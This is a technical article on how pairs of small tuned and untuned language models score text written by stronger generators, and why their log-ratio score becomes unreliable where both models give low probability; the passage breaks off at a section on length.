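# How pairs of small language models mis-score text written by much stronger models

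## How two small models score a larger model's text

Two small language models, one tuned and one untuned, can together score text with little compute. The tuned model has been trained towards some behaviour, most often towards answers that human raters prefer. The untuned model is usually the same model before that training. Given a prompt and the words written so far, each model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). A text scores high if the tuned model gives it more probability than the untuned model does, and low if the tuned model gives it less.

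Such pairs are easy to come by. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, took two ready-made pairs, with seven billion parameters per model, and used them to guide models as large as Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The stronger model that writes the text is the generator, and the pair can help it in several ways. In best-of-n sampling, the generator writes n responses to a prompt and the score decides which one to keep. In a guided search, such as the chunk-level beam search of Zhou and colleagues, the generator writes a few tokens at a time and the score decides which partial responses to continue. In preference labelling, the score ranks responses so that the best and the worst can serve as the "chosen" and "rejected" examples in a larger model's training. (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, a 2025 paper, describes a close relative of this last use, which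 ranks by the weak models' plain log-probabilities instead of a ratio.)

All of these uses apply the pair to text that neither small model wrote. The score becomes hard to trust when both models assign that text a very low probability.

### The log-ratio score

Write π(y | x) for the probability that a model π gives to a response y after a prompt x. The model works token by token, so this probability is a product with one factor per token, each factor depending on the prompt and the tokens before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

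log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token with probability 0.5 contributes −0.69 nats, and a token with probability 0.01 contributes −4.6.

The log-ratio score subtracts one such sum from the other. With π⋆ for the tuned model and π_ref (for "reference") for the untuned one, it is

s(x, y) = log π⋆(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

Suppose the prompt asks for a verdict on a film and the response has three tokens, with these invented probabilities:

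| Token | Tuned model | Untuned model | Ratio | Log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| quiet | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.5 | +0.41 |
| triumph | 0.10 | 0.04 | 2.5 | +0.92 |
| Whole response | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 3.0 | +1.10 |

The response is three times as probable under the tuned model, so its score is log 3, or 1.10 nats. The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it would still be 1.10 if both were a billion times smaller. In practice, the sum also includes the marker that ends the response.

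The two small models share a vocabulary of tokens, but the generator may use a different one. Zhou and colleagues therefore convert the generator's tokens back into text and split that text again with the pair's vocabulary. Because the score needs only the generator's text, it works even with commercial models whose probabilities are hidden.

### Why the score can stand for a reward

Under an idealised account of preference tuning, the score equals a measure of quality up to a scale and a constant. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual procedure. A model first learns to imitate good answers, which gives the untuned model of the pair. It then writes two answers to each of many prompts, and human raters mark the better one. The theory supposes a hidden reward r(x, y) behind their choices: the chance that a rater prefers one answer to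 another depends only on the difference between the two rewards, through an S-shaped curve (the Bradley–Terry model). Training then looks for the model π that maximises

E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E_π is the average over responses that π generates. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the same responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The number β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the untuned model.

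This problem has an exact solution, and the proof is short. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a minimisation of the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Now define

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

π⋆(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The sum in Z(x) runs over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities in π⋆ add up to one. Substitution turns the quantity to minimise into KL(π ‖ π⋆) − log Z(x). The choice of π has no effect on Z(x), and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only at π = π⋆, so π⋆ is the optimum. It takes the untuned model and multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

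r(x, y) = β log(π⋆(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, since there are far too many responses to sum over. For a comparison between two responses to the same prompt this does not matter. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), which drops out of the difference:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β (s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂))

Of two responses to the same prompt, the one with the higher score thus has the higher reward. This may not hold for responses to different prompts. If one scores 4 and the other scores 2, we cannot tell which is better, because the two prompts may have different values of Z. Rafailov and colleagues also note that adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward changes neither the raters' predicted choices nor the optimal model, so comparisons within prompts cannot determine that function.

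Their method, DPO, uses the formula to train the tuned model directly, so that differences in β times the log-ratio predict which answer the raters chose. The resulting pair is an implicit reward model, because the reward is calculated from the two language models' probabilities. An explicit reward model has an added output layer that returns a single number. Pairs from reinforcement learning are also implicit reward models if the training penalised divergence from the starting model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses such a pair as a source of reward for training a stronger model.

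Guided search must also score incomplete responses, which requires a version of the formula for single tokens. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives one. For the optimal model, β times a token's log-ratio equals the reward for that token plus the change in the value V, which is the total reward expected from that point on, minus the penalty for moving away from the untuned model. Over a whole response the changes in V telescope, leaving the total reward minus V at the prompt, which takes the place of β log Z(x) in the earlier formula. A high score therefore means a partial response has good prospects only if the optimal small model writes the rest. In guided search the generator writes the rest, and Zhou and colleagues concede that the value is "not necessarily achievable by the searched policy".

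### The generator as a third model

The derivation involves two models, but in use there is a third, the generator. Zhou and colleagues explicitly keep the untuned small model in the score and replace it with the generator in the divergence penalty. They present this as a convenience, because one pair can then steer any generator without new training. In one set of experiments, they tuned GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and applied the resulting pair to generators as large as Llama-3-8B.

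The substitution also removes a safeguard. In ordinary preference tuning, the penalty preserves variety and stops the model from drifting away from the text on which the reward is accurate (Rafailov et al., 2023). A penalty that refers to the generator instead keeps the search close to text the generator tends to produce, which may be unlike anything in the pair's training data.

Scoring another model's text would be harmless if the pair encoded the true reward for every possible string, because the reward depends only on the text. But the pair learns from a finite set of comparisons, and the training loss depends on the log-ratio only for the responses in that set. In the standard procedure, those responses come from the untuned model. When they come from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues advise first training the untuned model on the preferred answers to reduce the mismatch. Neither procedure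 adds text from the larger model whose output the pair will later score.

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *W2S-AlignTree*, a method that steers a strong model with a small pair through tree search, state conditions under which the transfer would work. They imagine a strong tuned model and a strong untuned model whose log-ratio gives the true reward. They then assume that each small model's probabilities are proportional to those of its strong counterpart raised to a power α, with the same α for both. The small pair's reward then equals α times the true reward plus a constant, and the two rank all responses identically. For the realistic case they add an error term:

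small pair's reward = α · true reward + Δ(x, y)

The ranking survives, they argue, as long as Δ stays small or roughly constant across the candidates.

The algebra is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the small untuned model ranks every possible response by probability exactly as the strong one does. If the strong model ranks a sophisticated argument as highly probable, the small model must rank it just as high. This is least plausible for the responses that make a stronger generator worth using, and the derivation does not bound Δ on those responses.

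### Off-support text

No text lies outside a language model's support, which is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero. The last step of the model turns a raw number zᵢ for each token i into a probability through the softmax function, exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the exponential of any finite number is positive. A token whose raw number is 20 below the highest still receives a probability, though at most about two in a billion. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) treats the lack of exact zeros as a limitation and proposes a replacement that can return them. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes how a softmax leaves a small chance of drawing nonsensical tokens when generating text, and how some other decoders set those chances to zero. A scorer should use the full softmax probabilities, because a single zero would make the log-ratio infinite or undefined.

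For these pairs, text is off-support in a loose sense when it is so improbable under both small models that their training barely determined the probabilities they give it. The difference between their log-probabilities can still be computed. DPO's theory also requires the untuned model to give every response a positive probability. A softmax model always does, but that doesn't make the probabilities accurate.

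Every long text has a tiny total probability, so a tiny total is not in itself a sign of trouble. If the untuned model's own answers average 2 nats of improbability per token, a typical 300-token answer has a probability of about e⁻⁶⁰⁰. It is more useful to compare a response with text of the same length that the small models would plausibly write. A response averaging 5 nats per token would fall far outside that range. A plain sentence from a large model may be as probable under the pair as one of their own, so a strong generator's text is not always off-support.

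A response can be improbable in different places. Both small models were trained on many sentences that begin "The capital of Australia is", and both give very little probability to "contested" as the next word. The prefix is familiar but the token is unlikely, so most of the uncertainty is in one term of the sum. That term alone can exceed the film example's total score.

Deep inside a proof in strange notation, the prefix is unfamiliar but a closing bracket is almost certain. The bracket's score does not include the prefix's improbability, because each token's probability is conditional on the text before it. If both models give the bracket a probability above 0.9, the magnitude of its log-ratio is below 0.11 nats. Even if preference tuning never included such a prefix, this token can add little error.

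A whole response can also be of an unfamiliar kind, even if none of its tokens is unusual. Suppose a pair tuned on short summaries of forum posts has to score a 400-token legal analysis. If tuning happened to shift the log-probabilities of formal prose by 0.02 nats per token in one direction, the shift adds up to 8 nats, more than seven times the score of the film example, even though no rater ever judged a legal analysis.

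### What the average score measures

There is an exact statement of what the score measures when the text comes from a third model. Let g be the generator, and average the score over its responses to a prompt. Adding and subtracting log g inside the average gives

E_g[log π⋆ − log π_ref] = E_g[log g − log π_ref] − E_g[log g − log π⋆]

Each term on the right is a KL divergence, so

E_g[log(π⋆/π_ref)] = KL(g ‖ π_ref) − KL(g ‖ π⋆)

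Both divergences must be finite, since otherwise the right-hand side could be infinity minus infinity. They are always finite for softmax models with a limit on response length. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) states the same identity for the next token after a fixed prefix.

The average score is thus the generator's distance from the untuned model minus its distance from the tuned one (using "distance" loosely, because KL is not symmetric). It is positive if the generator is closer to the tuned model. *Beyond the Kullback–Leibler divergence* (2026) gives the averages for text from either member of the pair. They are KL(π⋆ ‖ π_ref) for the tuned model, which is never negative, and −KL(π_ref ‖ π⋆) for the untuned model, which is never positive. For text from a third model, the average can have either sign, and the closer member of the pair may still be very far from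 the generator. Economists use the same arithmetic to compare models that are all wrong. In *Does Calibration Pick the Right Model?* (2026), the model with the higher expected log-likelihood is the one closer to the data.

Closeness need not track quality either. Imagine that only three responses to a prompt are possible, and that the expert one is best:

| Response | Untuned | Tuned | Score (nats) | Generator |
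|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.69 | 0.05 |
| Polished | 0.38 | 0.69 | +0.60 | 0.15 |
| Expert | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.69 | 0.80 |

Tuning made the small model more likely to write the polished response and less likely to write either the clumsy or the expert one. The generator writes the expert response four times out of five, and its average score is 2.69 − 3.19 = −0.50 nats, lower than the tuned small model's own average of about +0.20. The two numbers subtracted are the generator's divergences from the small models. Both are several times larger than the difference between them, which is typical of a generator that resembles neither small model.

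Researchers in machine translation met this weakness years earlier. To find training sentences for a particular domain, they scored each candidate sentence by the log-ratio of the probabilities that an in-domain and a general language model gave it, divided by its length, and kept the highest-scoring ones. *Exploiting Out-of-Domain Data Sources for Dialectal Arabic Statistical Machine Translation* (2015) describes the method. In *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data*, Axelrod (2017) accepted that the method was effective and needed few resources, but objected that the chosen sentences are "simply well-liked by the in-domain model", which he considered necessary but not sufficient for good training data.

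How much the identity matters depends on how the scores are used. In best-of-n sampling, one generator produces all the candidates for a single prompt. Any offset they share cancels out, as Z(x) does, so the responses may still be ranked correctly even if the generator's average score is poor. In a preference dataset that mixes answers from several generators, the answers don't all share the same offset, so the score may favour those from whichever generator is closer to the tuned model, regardless of quality.

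## Why the ratio is unreliable where both models give low probability

DPO fits the tuned model to a finite list of raters' choices. For a prompt x with a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

−log σ(β (s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻)))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the S-shaped curve of the Bradley–Terry model. Training minimises the average of this loss over the list. Each comparison enters through a single number, the difference between two scores. Two tuned models that agree on all these differences have the same loss, even if they disagree about every other text.

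### What the preference loss leaves open

The rule that probabilities add up to one constrains a response's score only if the response has appreciable probability. The less probable a response is, the more its score can vary without affecting the loss. The untuned model stays fixed during preference training, so raising a response's score by d nats means multiplying its probability under the tuned model by eᵈ. If that probability was p, the extra p(eᵈ − 1) must come from other responses. With p = 0.1, a rise of 2 nats requires 0.64 of the 0.9 held by other responses. With p = e⁻⁶⁰⁰, a rise of 5 nats requires only 147 × e⁻⁶⁰⁰, which can come from other responses without any measurable effect on the training comparisons.

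A real network cannot set each response's probability separately, because all responses share the same parameters. The tuned model usually starts as a copy of the untuned one, so every text initially has a score of exactly zero. Each training step then widens the gap between some y⁺ and y⁻, and the scores of all other texts move as a side effect. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a small step of size η changes the reward of an unseen response by −η times the inner product of that reward's gradient and the gradient of the loss on the training comparison. The change is large when the reward and the loss depend on the same parameters in similar ways.

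The score of an off-support text is the sum of such side effects. They may well move the score in the right direction, since a change that favours clear answers to one question probably favours clear answers to another. But that depends on how the network generalises, because no rater has judged text of this kind.

In one simplified setting, the side effects carry no information. Razin and colleagues assume that every training response is one token long and that training changes only the model's last layer, which turns an internal representation of the prompt into a raw score for each token. A token's log-probability is its raw score minus a normalising term. Because y⁺ and y⁻ follow the same prompt, they share this term, and it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from the other. Each training step therefore changes only the weights of those two tokens.

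If each token has its own separate weights, tuning does not change the logits of two tokens that never occur in the training responses. The ratio of their probabilities is then the same in the tuned and untuned models, so the two tokens get equal scores. The pair of models ranks them no better than chance, even if it fits every training comparison perfectly. In a full network, tokens share weights, so unseen responses do get different scores, but these often follow wording more than meaning.

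### Estimating a ratio across a gap

Statisticians meet a similar difficulty in density-ratio estimation, where they estimate the ratio p(x)/q(x) of two probability densities from samples of each. A common method trains a classifier to tell samples of p from samples of q. With equal numbers of samples and perfect training, the classifier's odds in favour of p at a point x equal p(x)/q(x).

Preference training has the same form. Suppose that, for some prompt, the chosen responses come from a distribution p and the rejected ones independently from a distribution q. Given two responses a and b without labels, the probability that a is the chosen one is

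p(a)q(b) / (p(a)q(b) + p(b)q(a)) = σ(log(p(a)/q(a)) − log(p(b)/q(b)))

The expected loss is therefore lowest when β times the log-ratio score equals log(p/q), up to a constant. The pair in effect estimates how much more common a response is among chosen answers than among rejected ones.

Classifier-based estimates of a density ratio fail when the two distributions, p and q, are far apart. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, named this the density-chasm problem and observed it once the KL divergence between p and q exceeded about 20 nats. It arises because a classifier can separate the samples almost perfectly while estimating the ratio poorly. A comparison with a margin of m nats in the right direction has a logistic loss of log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is 0.007 at a margin of 5, 0.00005 at 10 and 0.000000002 at 20. Between margins of 10 and 20, the implied ratio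 grows by a factor of 22,000, but the loss falls by less than 0.00005.

Rhodes and colleagues isolated the cause with a toy problem. They took two normal distributions centred on the same point, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of one millionth. Their classifier had a single adjustable parameter and could represent the correct ratio exactly. They searched a grid of parameter values, which ruled out poor optimisation. With 10,000 samples, the value that minimised the loss still lay far from the true one, so the finite sample alone was enough to produce the failure. Over the range that they plotted, exponentially more samples brought only a linear fall in the error. (By the standard formula for normal distributions, the divergence of the narrow one from the broad one is only about 13 nats here, so 20 is a rough guide.)

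Gaps of this size arise easily in long responses. If a small model assigns a generator's text an average log-probability just 0.1 nats per token lower than the generator does, the divergence over 300 tokens is 30 nats.

The analogy has limits. When the pair scores a response, software computes the ratio of the two models' probabilities directly, so there is no sampling error. The uncertainty is whether that ratio reflects what raters would prefer. Rhodes and colleagues also had samples from both sides of their gap. The pair's gap is between its training responses and the generator's text, and the pair is worse off in that it may have no labelled comparisons for the generator's text.

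The remedy of Rhodes and colleagues is to cross the gap in small steps. They blend samples from p and q in gradually changing proportions, which gives a chain of intermediate distributions p₀, p₁, …, pₘ with p at one end and q at the other. They estimate the ratio between each pair of neighbours and multiply the results:

p₀/pₘ = (p₀/p₁) × (p₁/p₂) × … × (pₘ₋₁/pₘ)

Neighbouring distributions overlap, so a classifier cannot separate them easily and has to estimate their ratio accurately. A follow-up, *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023), calls this a divide-and-conquer strategy and lists alternatives, such as replacing the logistic loss with an exponential loss for certain families of distributions.

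It is hard to see how to do the same for a small pair. For discrete data, Rhodes and colleagues form blends by taking some positions from one sample and the rest from another. With two answers to a question, this would splice the start of one onto the end of the other, and raters would struggle to judge the result. A more natural chain would use answers from generators of increasing strength, with raters comparing answers at every stage. Collecting those comparisons is expensive, and much of the appeal of a ready-made pair is that it needs no new labels.

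The same paper also offers some evidence in favour of the pair. Each classifier in the chain is trained on samples near its own stage, but all of them must finally evaluate the same point, which may be unlike anything in some classifiers' training samples. Rhodes and colleagues did not find this to be a problem in their experiments. They suspect that sharing parameters between the classifiers helps, and they say the question deserves deeper analysis. Extrapolation across a gap can therefore succeed, but the training loss does not guarantee it.

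### Single tokens in the tail

A few extreme terms can dominate the log-ratio score. Suppose the tuned model gives a token a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and the untuned model gives it 1 × 10⁻⁷. The log-ratio is ln 30, or 3.40 nats. That is almost five times the contribution of a token with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.20, which adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

Models have much less evidence for the probabilities of rare tokens than for those of common ones. If a model learned only by counting, 10,000 occurrences of a context would include about 2,000 of a token with probability 0.20, enough to estimate that probability to within roughly 2 per cent. A token with probability 10⁻⁷ would appear about once in ten million occurrences. Neural networks need less data because they generalise from similar contexts, but they see few examples of rare tokens there too.

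Ordinary language-model training also does very little to correct very low probabilities. At each step it lowers the logits of the tokens that did not occur in proportion to their current probabilities, so a token at 10⁻⁷ is pushed down two million times less than one at 0.20. Errors in these low probabilities also barely affect the loss, because wasting a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁶ on a token adds only about 3 × 10⁻⁶ nats each time another token occurs. Taking the logarithm then magnifies the remaining error. Adding one millionth to a probability of 0.20 changes its logarithm by 0.000005 nats, while adding it to a probability of 10⁻⁷ changes the logarithm by 2.4 nats.

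*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) offers a simple model of this tail, treating a language model's next-token probabilities as a mixture of the true distribution of the language and a smoothing distribution that is almost even across the vocabulary. They reason that the training loss grows without limit as the probability of an observed token approaches zero, so unless a model can identify exactly which tokens are impossible, it has to give every token a little probability to keep the loss down.

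In their example, the true distribution has a weight of at least 0.8. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, smoothing then adds at most about 0.2/50,000, or 4 × 10⁻⁶, to any one token's probability. The tail token above has a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁶ under the tuned model, so smoothing alone could account for that probability.

The same idea applies to both members of the pair. Write p₁ and p₀ for what the tuned and untuned models have really learned about the next token v, and u for a smoothing distribution close to 1/50,000 for every token:

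tuned model: (1 − ε₁) p₁(v) + ε₁ u(v)

untuned model: (1 − ε₀) p₀(v) + ε₀ u(v)

If p₁(v) and p₀(v) are both much smaller than the smoothing terms ε₁ and ε₀, the ratio is close to ε₁/ε₀ and the log-ratio is close to ln(ε₁/ε₀), whatever the token. An apt technical term, a misspelling and a stray character from another script therefore all receive nearly the same score.

The transition can even reverse the sign. Let ε₀ be 0.01 and ε₁ be 0.03, and take a token that preference tuning has made half as likely, so that its log-ratio ought to be −0.69:

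| Learned probability under the untuned model | Log-ratio after smoothing (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.71 |
| 10⁻⁴ | −0.70 |
| 10⁻⁵ | −0.62 |
| 10⁻⁶ | −0.09 |
| 10⁻⁷ | +0.77 |
| 0 | +1.10 |

Down to about 10⁻⁵ the score is nearly right. Below 10⁻⁶, a token that tuning discouraged earns a bonus.

It is theoretically unclear whether tail tokens gain or lose. Preference tuning may concentrate probability on fewer tokens and so make ε₁ smaller than ε₀, which would penalise every tail token. Hewitt and colleagues assume instead that smoothing is heavier where the true distribution is more concentrated. In their model, a token that the true distribution rules out has a probability of at most αe⁻ʰ, where α is a constant and h is the entropy of the true distribution (its average improbability per token, in nats). If both small models reached this limit with the same α, the tail log-ratio would be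 h₀ − h₁. A tuned model that was 1 nat more certain about the next token would then give every tail token a bonus of 1 nat. Hewitt and colleagues say the link between smoothing and entropy is probably their most tenuous assumption. Under either account, the tail log-ratio can change from one position to the next, which would look like noise in the total.

The largest terms arise when only the untuned model is in its tail. Suppose the tuned model gives a token a probability of 0.01, while the untuned model gives it just the smoothing share of 2 × 10⁻⁷. The log-ratio is then 10.8 nats. If the smoothing weight ε₀ were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the log-ratio would be 13.1 nats. Its positive sign is correct, since tuning made the token more likely, but its size depends on a smoothing weight that has nothing to do with the raters' choices.

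Hewitt and colleagues present the mixture as an idealisation, and real tails are not flat. After "The capital of Australia is", a decent small model gives "contested" more probability than it gives a random bracket. The two models in a pair also share most of their training, so their tails should resemble each other more than those of unrelated models. The formula ln(ε₁/ε₀) is a limit that real tokens approach to different degrees.

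A tail token can also affect the terms that follow it. Hewitt and colleagues illustrate this with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it. When the model is smoothed by spreading some probability evenly over all words, it generates nonsense as soon as it samples a word it never saw in that context, because the next prediction then depends on a sequence that never occurred in training. Modern networks handle unfamiliar prefixes far better, as in the example of the closing bracket in strange notation. But in a response full of words that the small models would not have chosen, many ordinary tokens also follow prefixes unlike those in preference training.

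### How language models misjudge rare text

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so it is hard to check a language model's estimate. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by using an artificial language. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 from scratch on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language, so they knew the exact probability of every sentence. They then drew a million sentences from it, trained new models on them, and tested these models on 500,000 fresh sentences. They measured the error for each sentence as the new model's log-probability minus the true log-probability.

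The new models gave most of the fresh sentences too little probability, and the shortfall grew faster than proportionally as sentences became rarer. This held for GPT-2 models and for LSTMs, an older type of network, and the small and medium GPT-2 models differed little. LeBrun and colleagues perturbed good sentences to make ill-formed ones, and found that the models gave these too much probability. This accounted for some of the missing probability, and none of it had gone to common sentences. More training data reduced the shortfall without removing it. The setting was favourable, because several of the models had the same architecture as the model that defined the language.

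These errors do not carry over directly to the log-ratio score. If e₁ and e₀ are the errors of the tuned and untuned models, each measured against an ideal version of the same model, the computed score equals the ideal score plus e₁ − e₀. If both models underestimate a sentence's log-probability by 20 nats, the errors cancel and the score is right. LeBrun and colleagues measured single models without preference tuning, so they did not measure this difference directly. Much of the error probably does cancel, because the tuned model starts as a copy of the untuned one. The cancellation has to be very close, though, because errors of 20 and 22 nats would leave a difference of 2 nats, which is more than the whole score of the film example. Today's seven-billion-parameter pairs were trained on far more text than the models LeBrun and colleagues tested, so their errors on comparable sentences should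 be smaller.

LeBrun and colleagues also tracked the errors during training. By about the fifth pass through the data, the medium GPT-2 had recovered the true probabilities of its training sentences almost perfectly, whether they were rare or common. It still underestimated the probabilities of sentences it had not seen, and the error remained worse for rarer ones, so rarity was a problem only when the model had to generalise.

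### A threshold for plausible tokens

Tail ratios became a practical problem in contrastive decoding, a way of generating text with two language models that Li and colleagues introduced in *Contrastive Decoding* (2022). One model is the expert and the other, usually smaller, is the amateur. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) gives GPT2-XL and GPT2-Small as a typical choice. At each step the method looks for the token with the highest value of

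log p_expert(v) − log p_amateur(v)

The idea is to keep what the expert does well and remove the habits that it shares with the amateur.

A search over the whole vocabulary would give high scores to many bad tokens (false positives). Among 50,000 tokens, some will have a tiny probability under both models and a large ratio by chance. A token with probabilities of 3 × 10⁻⁶ under the expert and 1 × 10⁻⁷ under the other model would beat one with 0.40 and 0.20. The most predictable tokens would be the easiest to beat. In the middle of a long name, both models may give the next piece a probability close to 1, such as 0.99 and 0.98. The log-ratio is then only 0.01, so nearly any low-probability token that happens to favour the expert would score higher.

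*Contrastive Decoding* therefore restricts the choice to tokens that the expert considers plausible. A token v stays in the running only if

p_expert(v) ≥ α × (the expert's highest probability for any token)

where α lies between 0 and 1. All other tokens receive a score of minus infinity. With α = 0.1 and a top probability of 0.40, the cut-off is 0.04, and the tail token is out. Where the expert gives one token 0.99, only that token survives. Where the expert spreads its probability over many options, the cut-off falls and more of them remain.

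The threshold works well for generation because skipping a token does little harm. The expert's most probable token always passes, so the method always has at least one token to choose. A pair that scores finished text can't skip a token, because the generator has already written it and the score must include a value for it.

Applying the rule unchanged, with a score of minus infinity for every implausible token, would discard most long responses. If 1 per cent of a generator's tokens fall below the threshold, independently of one another, about 5 per cent of its 300-token responses contain no such tokens. Many of the discarded tokens would be perfectly good. Hewitt and colleagues report that after "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96. The cut-off at α = 0.1 is therefore 0.096, and "My name was" would fail because all continuations other than "is" have a combined probability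 of 0.04.

A milder rule skips the tokens to which both models give low probability and adds up the log-ratios of the rest. This removes the noise, but the skipped tokens tend to be the places where the generator departs from what a small model would write. If a strong answer differs from a mediocre one through an unexpected word such as "contested", the score ignores the difference. Skipping a token also amounts to giving it a log-ratio of zero, which is a relative gain for the response if ordinary tokens average slightly below zero and a relative loss if they average above it.

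Clipping keeps every token but limits how much each can contribute. With a limit of 1 nat in either direction, the tail token's log-ratio drops from 3.40 to 1.00, so a single extreme value has less effect on the total. But the token still counts for more than the well-founded 0.69, and twenty such tokens with the same sign shift the total by 20 nats. Clipping also removes useful information. If a model tuned for refusals gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.5 as the first word and its untuned counterpart gives it 0.005, the log-ratio of 4.6 nats is large because tuning had a large effect on a fairly common token. A limit of 1 nat would reduce it to the same value as the tail token.

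A designer might instead penalize improbable responses, for instance by adding a small multiple of the tuned model's log-probability to the score. Off-support text would then need a high log-ratio to win. But the penalty also lowers the scores of good responses that the pair would be unlikely to generate. In the earlier example with three responses, the clumsy and expert responses both scored −0.69, and the tuned model gave them probabilities of 0.30 and 0.01 respectively. Adding one tenth of the log-probability lowers the clumsy response's score to −0.81 and the expert response's to −1.15, so the clumsy response now ranks higher. Strengthening the penalty makes the pair favor text more like its own, which reduces the benefit of using a stronger generator.

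When both models give a word low probability, the two probabilities do not contain enough information to separate an excellent unexpected word from a bad one, so neither these rules nor any other function of the two probabilities can do it. A threshold can still be useful as a warning, because the share of tokens below it gives a rough idea of how much of a score depends on poorly determined ratios.

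### Re-encoding the generator's text

When the small models and the generator have different vocabularies, the small models' tokenizer has to retokenize the generator's text, which can create tokens with low probability under both models even in ordinary text. This usually does little harm for a complete response, because the small models were trained on text split by the same tokenizer. Both models also score the same tokens, so the effects partly cancel in the log-ratio.

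Partial responses are more prone to this problem because chunk-level beam search stops the generator after a fixed number of its own tokens, which may be in the middle of a word. Suppose a chunk ends in "solve the quad" and the generator is about to write "ratic equation". If the pair's vocabulary has a single token for "quadratic", that token will have appeared many times after "solve the" in the small models' training data, and "quad" as a separate token hardly ever. Both models therefore give "quad" a very low probability, even though "quadratic" is an obvious word to use there, and the log-ratio for "quad" may be large in either direction.

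When a chunk ends partway through a word, the odd term this produces disappears once the next chunk completes the word and it is encoded as a single token. By then, the term may have determined which partial responses the search kept. The justification for scoring partial text also assumes that the terms for the first half stay the same when the second half arrives, but re-encoding changes a term the search has already used. Cuts inside a character cause a similar problem. Some vocabularies divide emoji and non-Latin characters into several pieces, and an incomplete character may turn into a replacement symbol that neither small model expects.

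A search could avoid most of this by scoring only up to the last complete word. The vocabularies would still split rare words, code and other languages differently, which changes both the number of terms in the sum and their size. The search can still work despite these differences, since Zhou and colleagues improved the output of generators with other vocabularies.

### Sound scores for improbable text

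So far, low probability has looked like a reason for distrust, but a ratio of two tiny probabilities can be perfectly informative. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can recognise correct answers that it could practically never write. Let C be the set of correct responses to a prompt. Their proof uses the earlier formula for π⋆, with a reward of δ > 0 for responses in C and zero for all others. The formula then multiplies the untuned probability of every correct response by exp(δ/β) before the division by Z. The implicit reward, β times the score, becomes

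δ − β log Z for a correct response

−β log Z for an incorrect response

Every correct response scores exactly δ higher than every incorrect one. The construction raises some probabilities and lowers none before dividing by Z, so Z is greater than one, and the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of less than exp(δ/β). If δ/β is 2 and the untuned model gives correct responses a total probability of e⁻⁵⁰, the tuned model gives them less than e⁻⁴⁸. In practice, the tuned model would never produce a correct response, even though the scores rank every correct response above every incorrect one.

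The theorem proves that such a model exists, but not that training would find it. Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that follow the connections in a network and visit each point exactly once. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is hard in general, as far as anyone knows. Each prompt described a network of ten points that contained at least one such cycle. The chosen response listed the points in an order that formed a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected response's order did not.

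Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on 1,000 of these comparisons and tested it on 200 new ones. As an implicit reward model, it ranked 99.3 per cent of the test comparisons correctly, compared with 98.0 per cent for an explicit reward model also built on Pythia-1B. They then asked the tuned model to write one cycle for every network in the training and test sets, and none was correct. The results were similar for networks of eight and twelve points and for other densities of connections.

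Zero successes in some 1,200 attempts is what one would expect from guessing. Ten points have 3.6 million orderings, and each cycle corresponds to only 20 of them, so a model that wrote random orderings would produce a given cycle about once in 180,000 attempts. This hardly matters for the present question, because the ratio still identified correct answers almost without error, even though the tuned model was no good at writing them.

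Unlike a pair used on a stronger generator's text, the model in this experiment was trained on 1,000 comparisons of the same format, length and kind of content as the 200 in the test, each labelled with the correct ordering. Training therefore constrained the ratio on this type of response, even though each response was improbable. In the simplified setting with one-token answers, by contrast, the pair could not rank two tokens that were missing from its training responses, even if both models gave them high probability.

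Low probability often accompanies missing training, but either can occur without the other. Training on one subject may also constrain the ratio on others. In another of Razin and colleagues' experiments, implicit reward models tuned on general chat picked the better response in 72 per cent of comparisons about mathematics and code. A pair whose preference data included answers from strong models may score such answers well despite their low probabilities. If a pair was tuned only on short summaries, it lacks relevant training for scoring a legal analysis, even one in plain words that both small models could easily have written.

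## How length enters the score

The log-ratio score has one term for every token, so a small error per token can become a large one over a whole response. To see how the errors add up, split the term for token t into three parts:

dₜ = qₜ + b + εₜ

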